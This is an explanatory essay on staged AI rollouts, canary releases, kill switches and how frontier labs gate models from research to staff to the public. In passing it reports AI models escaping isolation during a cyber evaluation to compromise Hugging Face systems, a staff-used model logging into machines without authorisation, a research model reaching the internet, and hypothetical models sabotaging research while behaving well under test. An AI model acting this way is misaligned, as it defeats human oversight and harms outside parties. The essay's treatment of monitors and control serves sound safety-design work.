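Altman rejects the charge of dishonesty. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, he first answered "I believe so" and then gave an unqualified yes, according to Quartz (2026). He called his removal by the board in November 2023 an "incredible betrayal" and said the directors had given him little justification beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors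 testified they had removed him over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight. One of them, Tasha McCauley, described growing doubts about whether the board had meaningful oversight of the company's commercial arm, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless Altman returned, and the board reversed his dismissal within days. Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. They might have had more success with a smaller power that they could use routinely, such as holding a single feature until they had read the safety board's decision.

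### Three objections to a second decider

A committee often knows less than the people who built the system, and this matters most for technical faults. The bank's risk committee is unlikely to realise that a late reply from the card system could make the assistant order two cards. It should therefore include someone who can read the logs, and it should question the builders before it decides. But the builders have no special knowledge of how many stolen cards the bank should accept in return for faster service. In the GPT-4o case, the expert testers were among the people with the most relevant knowledge, and the decision went against them. To give the decision to whoever knew most, OpenAI would have had to work out in advance who that was.

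A committee can also start approving changes without examining them. If it has an hour for 40 features, it has 90 seconds for each. The bank can prevent this by sending only serious changes to the committee and letting a colleague approve minor ones, such as a new greeting, which also limits the delay that approval boards cause. If a committee never refuses anything, it may be useless, or teams may be preparing carefully because they expect difficult questions. The bank could check whether the committee reads the records by occasionally submitting one with a planted fault, such as two fingerprints that don't match, while making sure that the flag can't be turned on.

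The last objection is that two deciders can each rely on the other. Suppose the researchers used to miss 20% of serious faults, but grow careless once they know a committee will check their work, and now miss 40%. If the committee catches half of the faults that reach it, 20% of all serious faults still get through, the same share as before the bank added the committee.

The bank can reduce this risk by giving each party a separate responsibility. The head of research is responsible for the correctness of the test results, and the head of the card department for whether reviewers compared the shadow choices fairly. The committee is responsible for exposing customers to the remaining errors. If the researchers tested the wrong version, they are at fault, although the committee should have noticed the error from the fingerprints. If the tests correctly predicted 300 wrong cancellations a month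 and the committee accepted that number, the committee is responsible when customers complain.

The record should also name anyone who overrules the committee. Warren and Trahan asked Altman for a flowchart of OpenAI's safety review showing who could veto a release and when someone else could override the veto. The bank could draw a similar chart in an afternoon. If its chief executive can activate card reissue against the committee's advice, the chart should show that, and he should have to sign the activation record.

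## How is a feature switched on in steps and switched off again?

The bank's committee has allowed the assistant to reissue cards for 1% of eligible requests during office hours. Engineers now have to make the program do exactly that. Someone also has to watch the results, because the committee will need them to decide whether to raise the share.

### Choosing who gets the feature first

A cautious team often starts with a named group, turning the flag on only for people on a list. The bank might list 200 employees who hold accounts there. They will ask for only a few new cards between them, so this step can catch only faults that affect almost everyone, such as a replacement card that never goes into the post. To find rarer faults, the bank needs a canary release.

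The program can pick 1% of customers by turning each account number into a figure from 0 to 99 that looks random but never changes. It then switches the feature on for customers whose figure is 0. To raise the share to 10%, an engineer widens the range to 0 to 9, which keeps the feature on for the first group.

The program picks customers rather than single requests because people write more than once. Google warns that a client's first request may go to the new version and change what the client asks next, and that the second request may then go to the old version. For example, if the assistant wrongly cancels a customer's card and staff handle her second message an hour later, the records could show the mistake as theirs.

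The assistant must also stay the same throughout the canary. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of how teams build AI systems that act through tools, lists prompts, tools, permissions and approval policies among the parts that may define a release. If an engineer rewords the assistant's instructions halfway through the month, the bank has tested two different versions, each with about half the data.

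The survey also describes the sequence one researcher recommends: replay, an isolated test, a canary, an independent review and then wider release. That order suits a change that can at worst produce an awkward sentence. For card reissue, the independent review has to come before the canary, because the canary already cancels real cards.

### How large a canary should be

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 3 wrong cancellations in 10,000 requests, the highest rate that was still plausible after the clean shadow run. A 1% canary handles 10,000 requests a month, so the bank should expect about three failures. The chance of at least one is:

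1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 95%

A 0.1% canary handles only 1,000 requests a month, and its chance of showing a failure is about 26%.

| Share of requests | Requests a month | Expected failures a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Time needed for a 95% chance | Expected failures in any three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 26% | 10 months | 0.03 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 3 | 95% | 1 month | 0.3 |
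| 10% | 100,000 | 30 | Over 99.9% | 3 days | 3 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 300 | Over 99.9% | 7 hours | 30 |

If one affected customer in five never complains, the 1% canary's chance of revealing a failure falls from 95% to 91%.

Whatever share of requests the feature handles, its first failure comes after it has handled about 3,300 on average. A small canary therefore still harms a first customer, but it limits how many more are harmed before anyone notices. Suppose it takes three days for a customer to find that her card has stopped working and for the bank to trace the cause. With the feature on for everyone, about 30 more customers would lose the use of a card in that time. With a 1% canary, probably none would. If the assistant were ten times worse than the bank feared, about 300 more customers would be affected with the feature on for everyone, and about 3 with the canary.

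This protection also slows detection. A 0.1% canary has a 74% chance of showing nothing in a month, so a clean month is weak evidence that the bank can safely go to 100%. The canary would still be useful for the first day or two, because the assistant would handle about 33 requests a day and a fault that affected half of them would show up on the first morning. Google recommends this kind of gradual canary, with a small first stage to catch unmistakable signs such as crashes and failed requests, and larger stages to test subtler measures.

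The usual advice for AI products is to move much faster. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests exposing a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours while watching delays, error rates and user feedback. At the bank, this would cover about 1,700 to 6,700 requests, with a 39% to 86% chance of including a wrong cancellation. Many of the affected customers would not notice before the trial ended. The advice makes sense for faults that appear in the logs immediately, unlike a wrong cancellation.

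Limiting the canary to office hours ensures that someone is on duty if the assistant goes wrong, but the committee then learns nothing about requests at night, when customers may be abroad or have been drinking. The committee should treat any extension of the hours as a new step, even if the share stays at 1%.

Thieves are harder to plan for. A month's canary, like the shadow run, includes about ten of them. If the assistant would believe one in four, there is a 94% chance that at least one gets a card. However, a thief who finds a story that works will still reach staff 99 times out of 100, because the customer he is impersonating is probably outside the canary. When he fails, he can't easily tell whether his story was bad or he was unlucky. Once the feature is on for everyone, every attempt reaches the assistant, and thieves have more reason to share a story that works. The theft rate could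 therefore rise each time the bank widens the release, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

### Stopping rules

The bank has to record results separately for the canary and for everyone else. In Google's example, a new version that fails on 20% of requests receives 5% of the traffic, so the service's overall error rate is only 1%, which engineers could mistake for ordinary noise. The bank's problem would be even harder to notice. If staff cancel the wrong card in 5 of every 10,000 requests and the assistant does so in 50, a 1% canary would raise the bank's overall rate only from 5 to 5.45 per 10,000.

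Google has automated this comparison with a shared service, described in *canary analysis* (2018). The service tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than a control group, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms, so it will miss a problem that harms both groups equally. For example, if the assistant overloads the card system, staff will slow down too, and the comparison will show no difference. Google advises checking fixed targets as well.

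A program that checks the results all day can raise false alarms because it checks so often. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes this problem at Netflix. The company's canary system used statistical tests that are valid only if the team looks once, at a time fixed in advance, but developers looked repeatedly to catch faults early. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on one look has about a 19% chance if the team looks ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first bad result.

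Netflix used sequential testing, which requires stronger evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays at the chosen level however often anyone checks the results. The team can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Lindon and colleagues also added a rule for ending the test when any remaining difference is too small to matter, because the canary test of a good release might otherwise never finish.

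Their test compares the whole range of results, because averages can hide the cases that matter. Netflix measures, among other things, how long a video takes to start after a viewer presses play. A new version could make a few viewers, often those with slow connections, wait much longer without changing the average. The bank has a similar problem if the assistant is faster for most customers but leaves a few without a card for two weeks.

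The committee's own rule, to pause at the fifth wrong cancellation in the first 10,000 requests, is safe to check continuously. The count can only go up, so frequent checks do not make it more likely to reach five. If the true rate is 3 in 10,000, the chance of a pause is about 18%, so the canary will probably reveal a failure without stopping. The committee intended this, since staff make mistakes more often than that.

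Some rules can take effect before anyone complains. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), another survey, suggests rolling back an agent's release after an alert about leaked data or an abnormal pattern of tool calls. The assistant should normally cancel only one card per conversation. If it cancels three, a program can block the next command and call the person on duty, who can find out later whether the customer had lost a wallet containing all three cards.

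Google advises using perhaps a dozen measures at most, because too many cause frequent false alarms, and operators then start to ignore the canary or turn it off. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a simpler restraint, the error budget. A service that aims to work 99.99% of the time may fail 0.01% of the time. Once it has used up that allowance, the team freezes all changes except urgent fixes until the service recovers or the month ends. The bank could refuse to widen card reissue in any month when wrong cancellations exceed a fixed number, whether staff or the assistant caused them.

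### How PayPal opens a model to its staff

A large company can build these steps into shared software so that each team doesn't have to invent its own. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal, where the authors work, does this. PayPal sends its requests to language models through a gateway, a checkpoint that controls who may use which model and how much they may spend. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and offered over 100 models.

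A new model goes through the gateway in four steps:

1. An administrator adds the model to a register, along with where it runs and what it costs. Software rejects entries that are inconsistent or incomplete.
2. The model remains "staged", and the gateway does not serve it, until it has at least one enabled deployment, meaning a place where it runs and can answer requests.
3. The administrator can first open it to a named list of people, with spending limits and an expiry date. A pilot, with a few small groups under different limits, is an alternative.
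4. The administrator "graduates" the model, which clears the list and makes it generally available.

None of this needs new code. Someone who requests a model they don't have permission to use gets the same "not found" reply as for a model that doesn't exist. The expiry date is especially useful because it ends forgotten trials automatically, so they don't become permanent.

Some people still can't use a model after it becomes generally available. A business unit can turn a model off for its own staff without asking anyone, but it can't turn on a model central administrators have locked. Raising a unit's spending limit normally needs approval, and nobody may approve their own request. The gateway can also tie an approval to the exact text the reviewer read, so it detects later edits. These approval rules cover only spending, so a company that copied the design for risky models would want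 a second person to approve graduation as well.

PayPal runs new controls in shadow mode before they block anyone. For a new spending limit, the gateway records whom it would have blocked but lets the request through. Without this step, a limit switched on in the last week of a month could immediately lock out heavy users, because limits count money already spent in the current period.

A faulty control can cause as much disruption as a faulty feature. Google (2026) reports that in February a configuration change to the safety filter for all its Gemini models led to overload errors for customers. The problem lasted almost two hours, until engineers restored the previous configuration and added capacity.

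A control in shadow mode only keeps a log, so it doesn't protect anyone. Delaying a spending limit by a few weeks costs some money, but a filter meant to stop card numbers from leaving the company lets them out every day it stays in shadow mode. For a filter like that, it is better to test first by replaying past requests, then do a short shadow run.

The gateway also distinguishes the *saved* version of a policy from the *enforced* one. If an update fails to load, the servers continue with the last version that worked, so a ban that an administrator has saved may not yet be in force. The administrator can check this by comparing the two version numbers. The bank would need the same display for its flag so that a committee that has ordered a stop can confirm that it has happened.

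Sasidharan and colleagues measure the gateway's speed and reliability, but not how many bad releases it has prevented. The gateway controls only access to a model. If PayPal used it for a card assistant, the gateway could ensure that only the listed customers' requests reached the new version, but not that the assistant chose the right card.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

The American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a flag activated code that the company had stopped using nine years earlier. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

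The old code, called Power Peg, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It counted the shares bought or sold so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now have kept sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

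In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. Engineers meant to delete Power Peg and reuse its flag for the new code. They installed the new code on a few servers at a time over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Staff could see a huge position building up in one account, but they did not know where it was coming from.

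In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. This made the problem worse, because orders were still arriving with the flag and those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Knight had no check that every server ran the approved version before the flag could have any effect. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the losses. Before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", which gave them a chance to catch the mistake. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

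Knight's gradual installation could not work as a canary because the stock exchange programme had not started, so the servers had no orders from it to handle. The first real test came on all eight servers at once.

Few companies consistently remove old flags. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 a month. In May 2026 the company classed 1,659 as stale, which means roughly that nobody had changed them for 90 days but the code still referred to them. Removing them by hand, at one to two hours each, would take thousands of hours.

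DoorDash now uses AI agents for much of this work. For each flag, an agent looks up the live setting and proposes which of the two paths to keep. An engineer confirms the choice, and another agent deletes the flag and the unused code. This check matters because the default written in the code may differ from the live value, so a careless cleanup could turn a feature on or off. Of 50 recent attempts, 45 produced a usable change, at an average cost of $4.79, and the engineers found no new bugs in any of the 50.

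### Google's unflagged code

On 12 June 2025 a fault at Google disrupted Gmail, Google Meet and dozens of its cloud products for about three hours, according to a short report by Google (2025). The fault came from code that engineers had installed two weeks earlier, according to Google's full report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The code belonged to Service Control, a system that checks whether each request to Google's services has permission and is within its quota. On 29 May engineers added a new kind of quota check without a feature flag and installed it one region at a time. The faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the installation, so every region appeared healthy. On 12 June a policy with blank fields was added, and Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. Service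 Control read the blank fields and crashed in every region.

Google could turn off the new check with a switch it calls a red button. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished applying the switch within 40. But in one large region, the restarting programs all contacted the same database at once and overloaded it, and recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, suspects that the red button was Google's main safety plan for the release, since engineers chose it so quickly. A red button is a poor substitute for a flag that is off by default, because with only the button, new code is active everywhere as soon as it is installed, and people can react only after it has done harm.

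The rollout therefore lacked a separate decision to activate the new check. Google has promised to put all changes to its critical programs behind flags that are off by default, and says that a flag would have led it to catch this fault in staging. That seems likely only if someone had also tested a policy with blank fields in staging. If Google had turned the flag on region by region and met no such policy, the check could have been on everywhere by 12 June, with the same result.

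Data needed a gate as well. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, Hochstein (2025) considers data changes more frightening than changes to code or configuration, and asks whether this was the first policy change since the new check was added. Google has also promised to spread such data gradually, with time to detect problems. The bank's equivalent might be a new list of card types. The assistant could handle the existing types perfectly for months, then cancel the wrong cards when another department adds a new one.

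Flags can also fail. In May 2025, according to an incident report by Google (2025), a configuration change mistakenly disabled a flag in the system that runs customers' virtual machines. Safety checks that should have forced a gradual rollout did not trigger, and the change spread quickly. The rollback took 26 minutes, but engineers began it more than six hours after the first alert because they first had to work out what was wrong. The bank's rehearsal, which returned new requests to staff within a minute, did not measure how long it would take to diagnose a problem.

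### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI said that a change to code the bot depended on had brought back a set of deprecated instructions (quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The change took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot.

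xAI looked for the cause by running the bot without particular lines of its instructions, and named three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat and strengthen the hatred in some conversations. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

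Other causes may have contributed. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, first said that the bot had been too willing to do what users asked. He later complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reprints. These explanations are compatible, because a model with a tendency to produce such replies might do so only when its instructions encourage them. But xAI had an interest in blaming a few lines it could delete, and its tests of those lines are the best evidence available only because outsiders could not run their own.

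If xAI's account is right, the company lacked a check on the complete instructions that the live bot received. Reviewing the main instruction file would not have caught the old lines, because they came from elsewhere in the program. Whenever any connected code changes, the bank's software could assemble the assistant's full instructions for a sample request and compare their fingerprint with the one in the approval record.

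xAI apparently also had no rule for when to stop the bot. The company said it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the bot kept posting until about three in the afternoon. Because the bot posted in public, pausing it before investigating would have been reasonable.

The Knight, Google and xAI cases are well known because the failures were public, so they can't show how often systems for switching features on and off fail. Google says that changes to programs or configurations trigger most of its incidents, but most changes may cause no incident. The cases are more useful for planning a rehearsal, which could leave one server out, send a blank field, and check whether anybody reads the warnings.

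### What rollback cannot undo

Even a working off-switch needs a plan for requests already under way. Suppose the bank turns off card reissue after the assistant has cancelled a customer's card but before it has ordered the new one. The assistant has stopped, as the bank wanted, but the customer now has no card and nobody knows she needs one.

For a planned stop, the bank can refuse new requests and let the current ones finish. PayPal does this with the servers that carry its voice calls. A server due for replacement stops taking new calls and has up to an hour to finish the existing ones, which may last 30 minutes. Sasidharan and colleagues report more than ten such replacements without a dropped call. In an emergency, the bank should block every card command at once and give staff a list of the half-finished requests.

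Staff can clear that list safely only if repeating a command does no harm. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe this as a requirement for the tools of Nubank's support agents, because a model may resend a command when the first reply is late or unclear. With such tools, a clerk can repeat an order for a replacement card without sending the customer two.

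Rollback does not reverse completed actions. Nubank logs every tool call, and with a similar log the bank could find each card that the faulty version had cancelled, call the customers and send replacements by courier. These new actions would repair some of the damage, but they wouldn't help a customer who had already missed a flight because her card stopped working. Similarly, when OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it could not undo the replies that users had already received.

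Knight could stop sending orders, but it could not return the shares for what it had paid. Its trades also affected traders outside the company. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some of them got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

Disclosing data is harder to undo than cancelling a card. If the assistant tells a thief where a customer lives, the bank can delete the message, but the thief still knows the address. A small canary may not limit this kind of harm. Google's calculation of the risk from canaries assumes that damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, and a footnote excludes incidents such as data leaks. If the assistant can read every customer's account, a single successful trick in a 1% canary might expose far more than 1% of the accounts. The bank should therefore let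 the canary version open only the accounts of customers in the canary group.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run it, cannot roll back the release. It can take down the download page, but people who have a copy can keep using it, change it and pass it on. A canary release doesn't solve this, because one recipient is enough to make the release permanent. A developer that wants a trial it can end has to run the model on its own servers and keep the weights there until it has seen the results.

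## How do frontier AI developers move a model from research to staff to the public?

In 2019 OpenAI released the weights of its model GPT-2 in stages, although it could not recall any weights once they were published. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes and worried that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest. It published the next two in May and August and the largest in November, almost nine months after announcing the model.

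OpenAI and several universities spent those months studying the model. By November the company had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people rated the largest version's writing only slightly more credible than the second largest's (6.91 versus 6.72 out of 10). But two recent computer science graduates had published their own copy of the largest version in August, so people could use that copy for the last ten weeks or so that OpenAI withheld the original.

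Delaying GPT-2's release had few drawbacks, and no disaster followed once it was out, though OpenAI could count only the misuse that someone noticed. Requiring approval only before publication was enough because, until then, the model did little more than write paragraphs for a few researchers. Today's frontier models, the most capable of their time, can write software and carry out long tasks by themselves, so developers need to require approval much earlier.

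### What an unreleased model can do

OpenAI's staff use a frontier model for real work before the public can. The model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures. A fault the model adds to ChatGPT's code could affect millions of people who have never used the model.

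Most failures in staff use are probably mundane. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it tested new safeguards on a model that had taken unwanted actions while staff were using it. The company replayed a small number of those tasks with the safeguards in place. They caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, after something the model had been using disappeared, it logged into other machines assigned to the employee it was working for without a good reason, then tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. The replay used tasks that had already gone wrong, so it can't show how well the safeguards would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

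Tests can affect outsiders too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

A model may also help build its successor. Suppose researchers use it to grade training examples, and it gives slightly too much credit to answers that flatter the user. The next model learns from those grades and flatters people more. Withdrawing the older model won't remove the fault from the newer one. This risk grows as developers hand more research to their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November 2026 Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

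A model that nobody is running can still do harm if someone steals its weights, because the thief can run it without the developer's monitoring. Postponing the release doesn't prevent theft, so the developer has to improve its security, ideally before it trains the model.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's November 2026 scheme divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. The safeguards matter as much as the model because a model that is safe enough in a sealed environment may not be safe enough with access to the company's source code.

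OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks it can reach. Classifiers are programs that judge users' requests and the model's actions and block dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for unusual behaviour so that staff can step in. If one of these fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or at least alert someone. 日本時事新聞 describes how the balance between them changes:

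| Stage | Use | Main protections | Checks before the model enters this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and experiments in a sealed environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Continual attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out of the environment |
| Internal deployment | Real work by staff, outside the sealed environment | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor; classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up as they would be for the public |
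| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests, including automated attacks; a review of alerts from staff use; for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations |

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping its tightest restrictions for the research stage, which has the fewest users. A model in training has not finished its safety training or passed the reviews for release. Researchers also sometimes run a model on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI ran 10,000 agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluids. And during training, a model takes huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so it limits what the model can access.

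A central system called the Control Room can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop function. If the Control Room fails, the model's output stops too.

Deciding to stop a job may take much longer than stopping it. On 20 September 2026, a research model gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only after two and a half hours. A faster way to stop the job would have saved little of that time if staff spent most of it working out what had happened. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This is probably the more useful change, although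 a false alarm can interrupt an expensive experiment.

OpenAI first intends to activate a model when it releases it to staff, a step the company calls a major change in risk. Beforehand, it tests for particular failures, such as the model getting around security restrictions. OpenAI also runs deployment simulation on past work from its coding tool, Codex. A model is easier to monitor if its written reasoning shows any plan to cheat, so OpenAI tests for this separately.

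Once staff have the model, OpenAI monitors everything it produces, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Staff who use Codex must normally also use Auto-Review, a program that checks the model's proposed actions and refers risky ones to the user. If the model proposed deleting a database, for example, an engineer might have to approve the deletion. This protects the database only if the engineer reads the request, and people who approve fifty harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

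Staff use gives OpenAI evidence about how the model behaves during long, real tasks, and the company reviews the alerts before a public release. It gives much less evidence about misuse, since few employees will try to use the model to build a weapon or commit a crime. Classifiers that work well for staff could still fail on the first day of public use, so the automated attacks and outside tests come before that release.

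After releasing a model, OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for people who misuse it. These investigators can compare several accounts, which a classifier judging one request can't do. For example, someone might spread the steps of a cyberattack over five accounts so that each request looks harmless. But the investigators may find the pattern only after the attack.

### Who takes the decisions at OpenAI

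The scheme describes the reviews more clearly than it describes who makes the decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 version of its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a Safety Advisory Group recommend what safeguards a model needs. The group is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

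The November scheme keeps much the same arrangement. The advisory group *may* examine the decisions at each stage. The committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit behind the company), oversees them. Every move therefore needs a safety review, but not necessarily one by the advisory group. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the advisory group decides if staff disagree.

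By the standards of the bank's risk committee, the advisory group is close to the evidence but not very independent. Its members help run a company that earns money from releases, and more senior people can overrule them. The board committee is further from commercial pressure, but oversight can mean anything from approving each move in advance to reading a report afterwards. A model's activation record should name who approved staff use and who could have stopped it.

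### Thresholds and stages

The 2025 framework bases safeguards on how dangerous a model's capabilities are. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model still in development reaches the higher level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The 2026 scheme instead bases protections on the model's stage in its life cycle, so every frontier model starts in isolation.

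A threshold lets developers avoid expensive precautions for harmless models. However, a developer has to test a model to know which level it has reached, and by then the dangerous capability may already exist. OpenAI faced this problem with its model Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that it was in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical for cybersecurity.

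OpenAI acted before the final rating. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks on the newest model it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. This was sensible, because waiting for certainty might have left a Critical model unprotected for weeks.

In late September, OpenAI went further. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documents before they *continue* any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which would put a gate inside the research stage. Ideally, the documents would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that it is hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one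 for an aircraft. Each more capable model may fail in new ways, whereas engineers already know a great deal about how wings fail.

Many developers now make commitments of this kind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares their published policies. METR found commitments to evaluate models during training as well as before and after deployment, and to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. The policies still differ, and a promise to test "during training" can mean testing every week or only once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal compliance, says that risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, which gives the company a lot of discretion.

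### What Anthropic delayed in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay about slowing AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely. He also describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily. Four of its measures involve waiting, and each holds up a different step:

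| Measure | What Anthropic held back | What could continue | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start of training | Pretraining of its next frontier model, from November to January | Smaller-scale research and development | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied with its safety and security |
| Pause in general release | Wide release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models | When its classifiers against misuse are good enough |
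| Limited staff use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | Limited use, with further testing | When testing and stronger monitoring allow it |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research to improve future models | Other uses of the model | 14 days after training |

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic postponed this phase for its latest model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay.

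Some press reports conflated these measures. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a delayed training run as a paused release. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei correctly on the release pause and the limits on staff use, but treats both as part of the six-week delay. A customer who read only these accounts might expect a finished model in January, but that is when Anthropic hopes to begin training it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, distinguishes the measures and notes that the company has not withdrawn any current model.

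Mixing up these measures also hides what each one is for. If Anthropic's classifiers are too weak to stop people using a model for cyberattacks, pausing general release helps, and the company can keep using the model internally. If the model might take unauthorised actions on Anthropic's own systems, the company has to restrict its staff's use of the model. Good security protects an existing model's weights better than either measure, so it makes sense to fix security before training a more valuable model.

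The 14-day wait addresses the risk that a model passes its faults to its successors. Suppose a new model secretly does bad work in one research task in 10,000, and testers can check 1,000 tasks a day. They have about a 75% chance of seeing bad work at least once in 14 days, and more than a 99% chance in 60 days. Both chances would be lower if testers failed to recognise some bad work or if the model behaved better when it suspected a test. According to Rojas, Amodei recommends that a law require a wait of more than 60 days. He calls Anthropic's shorter wait an experiment and says it may be lengthened.

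Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over a rival, the delay would use up about half of it. He expects smaller-scale research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's headline, so investors seem not to have minded much. But one day's share price is poor evidence of how much a delay hurts a company, especially one that had gone public 11 days earlier.

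In recent months, Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make its models more capable to work on alignment and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

Anthropic's measures are hard to judge because it hasn't said what counts as good enough. The essay's account of the release pause mentions classifiers that fell short of a standard, but the public hasn't seen that standard, or the one for the decision in January, and can't check either. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress, but Anthropic may accept less progress if it is behind a competitor by then. Johnson reads the essay as a warning that Anthropic won't stand by while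 others overtake it. To address competitive pressure, Amodei asks for a law that would slow everyone and require developers to assess risks before training or internal deployment.

### Access for selected users

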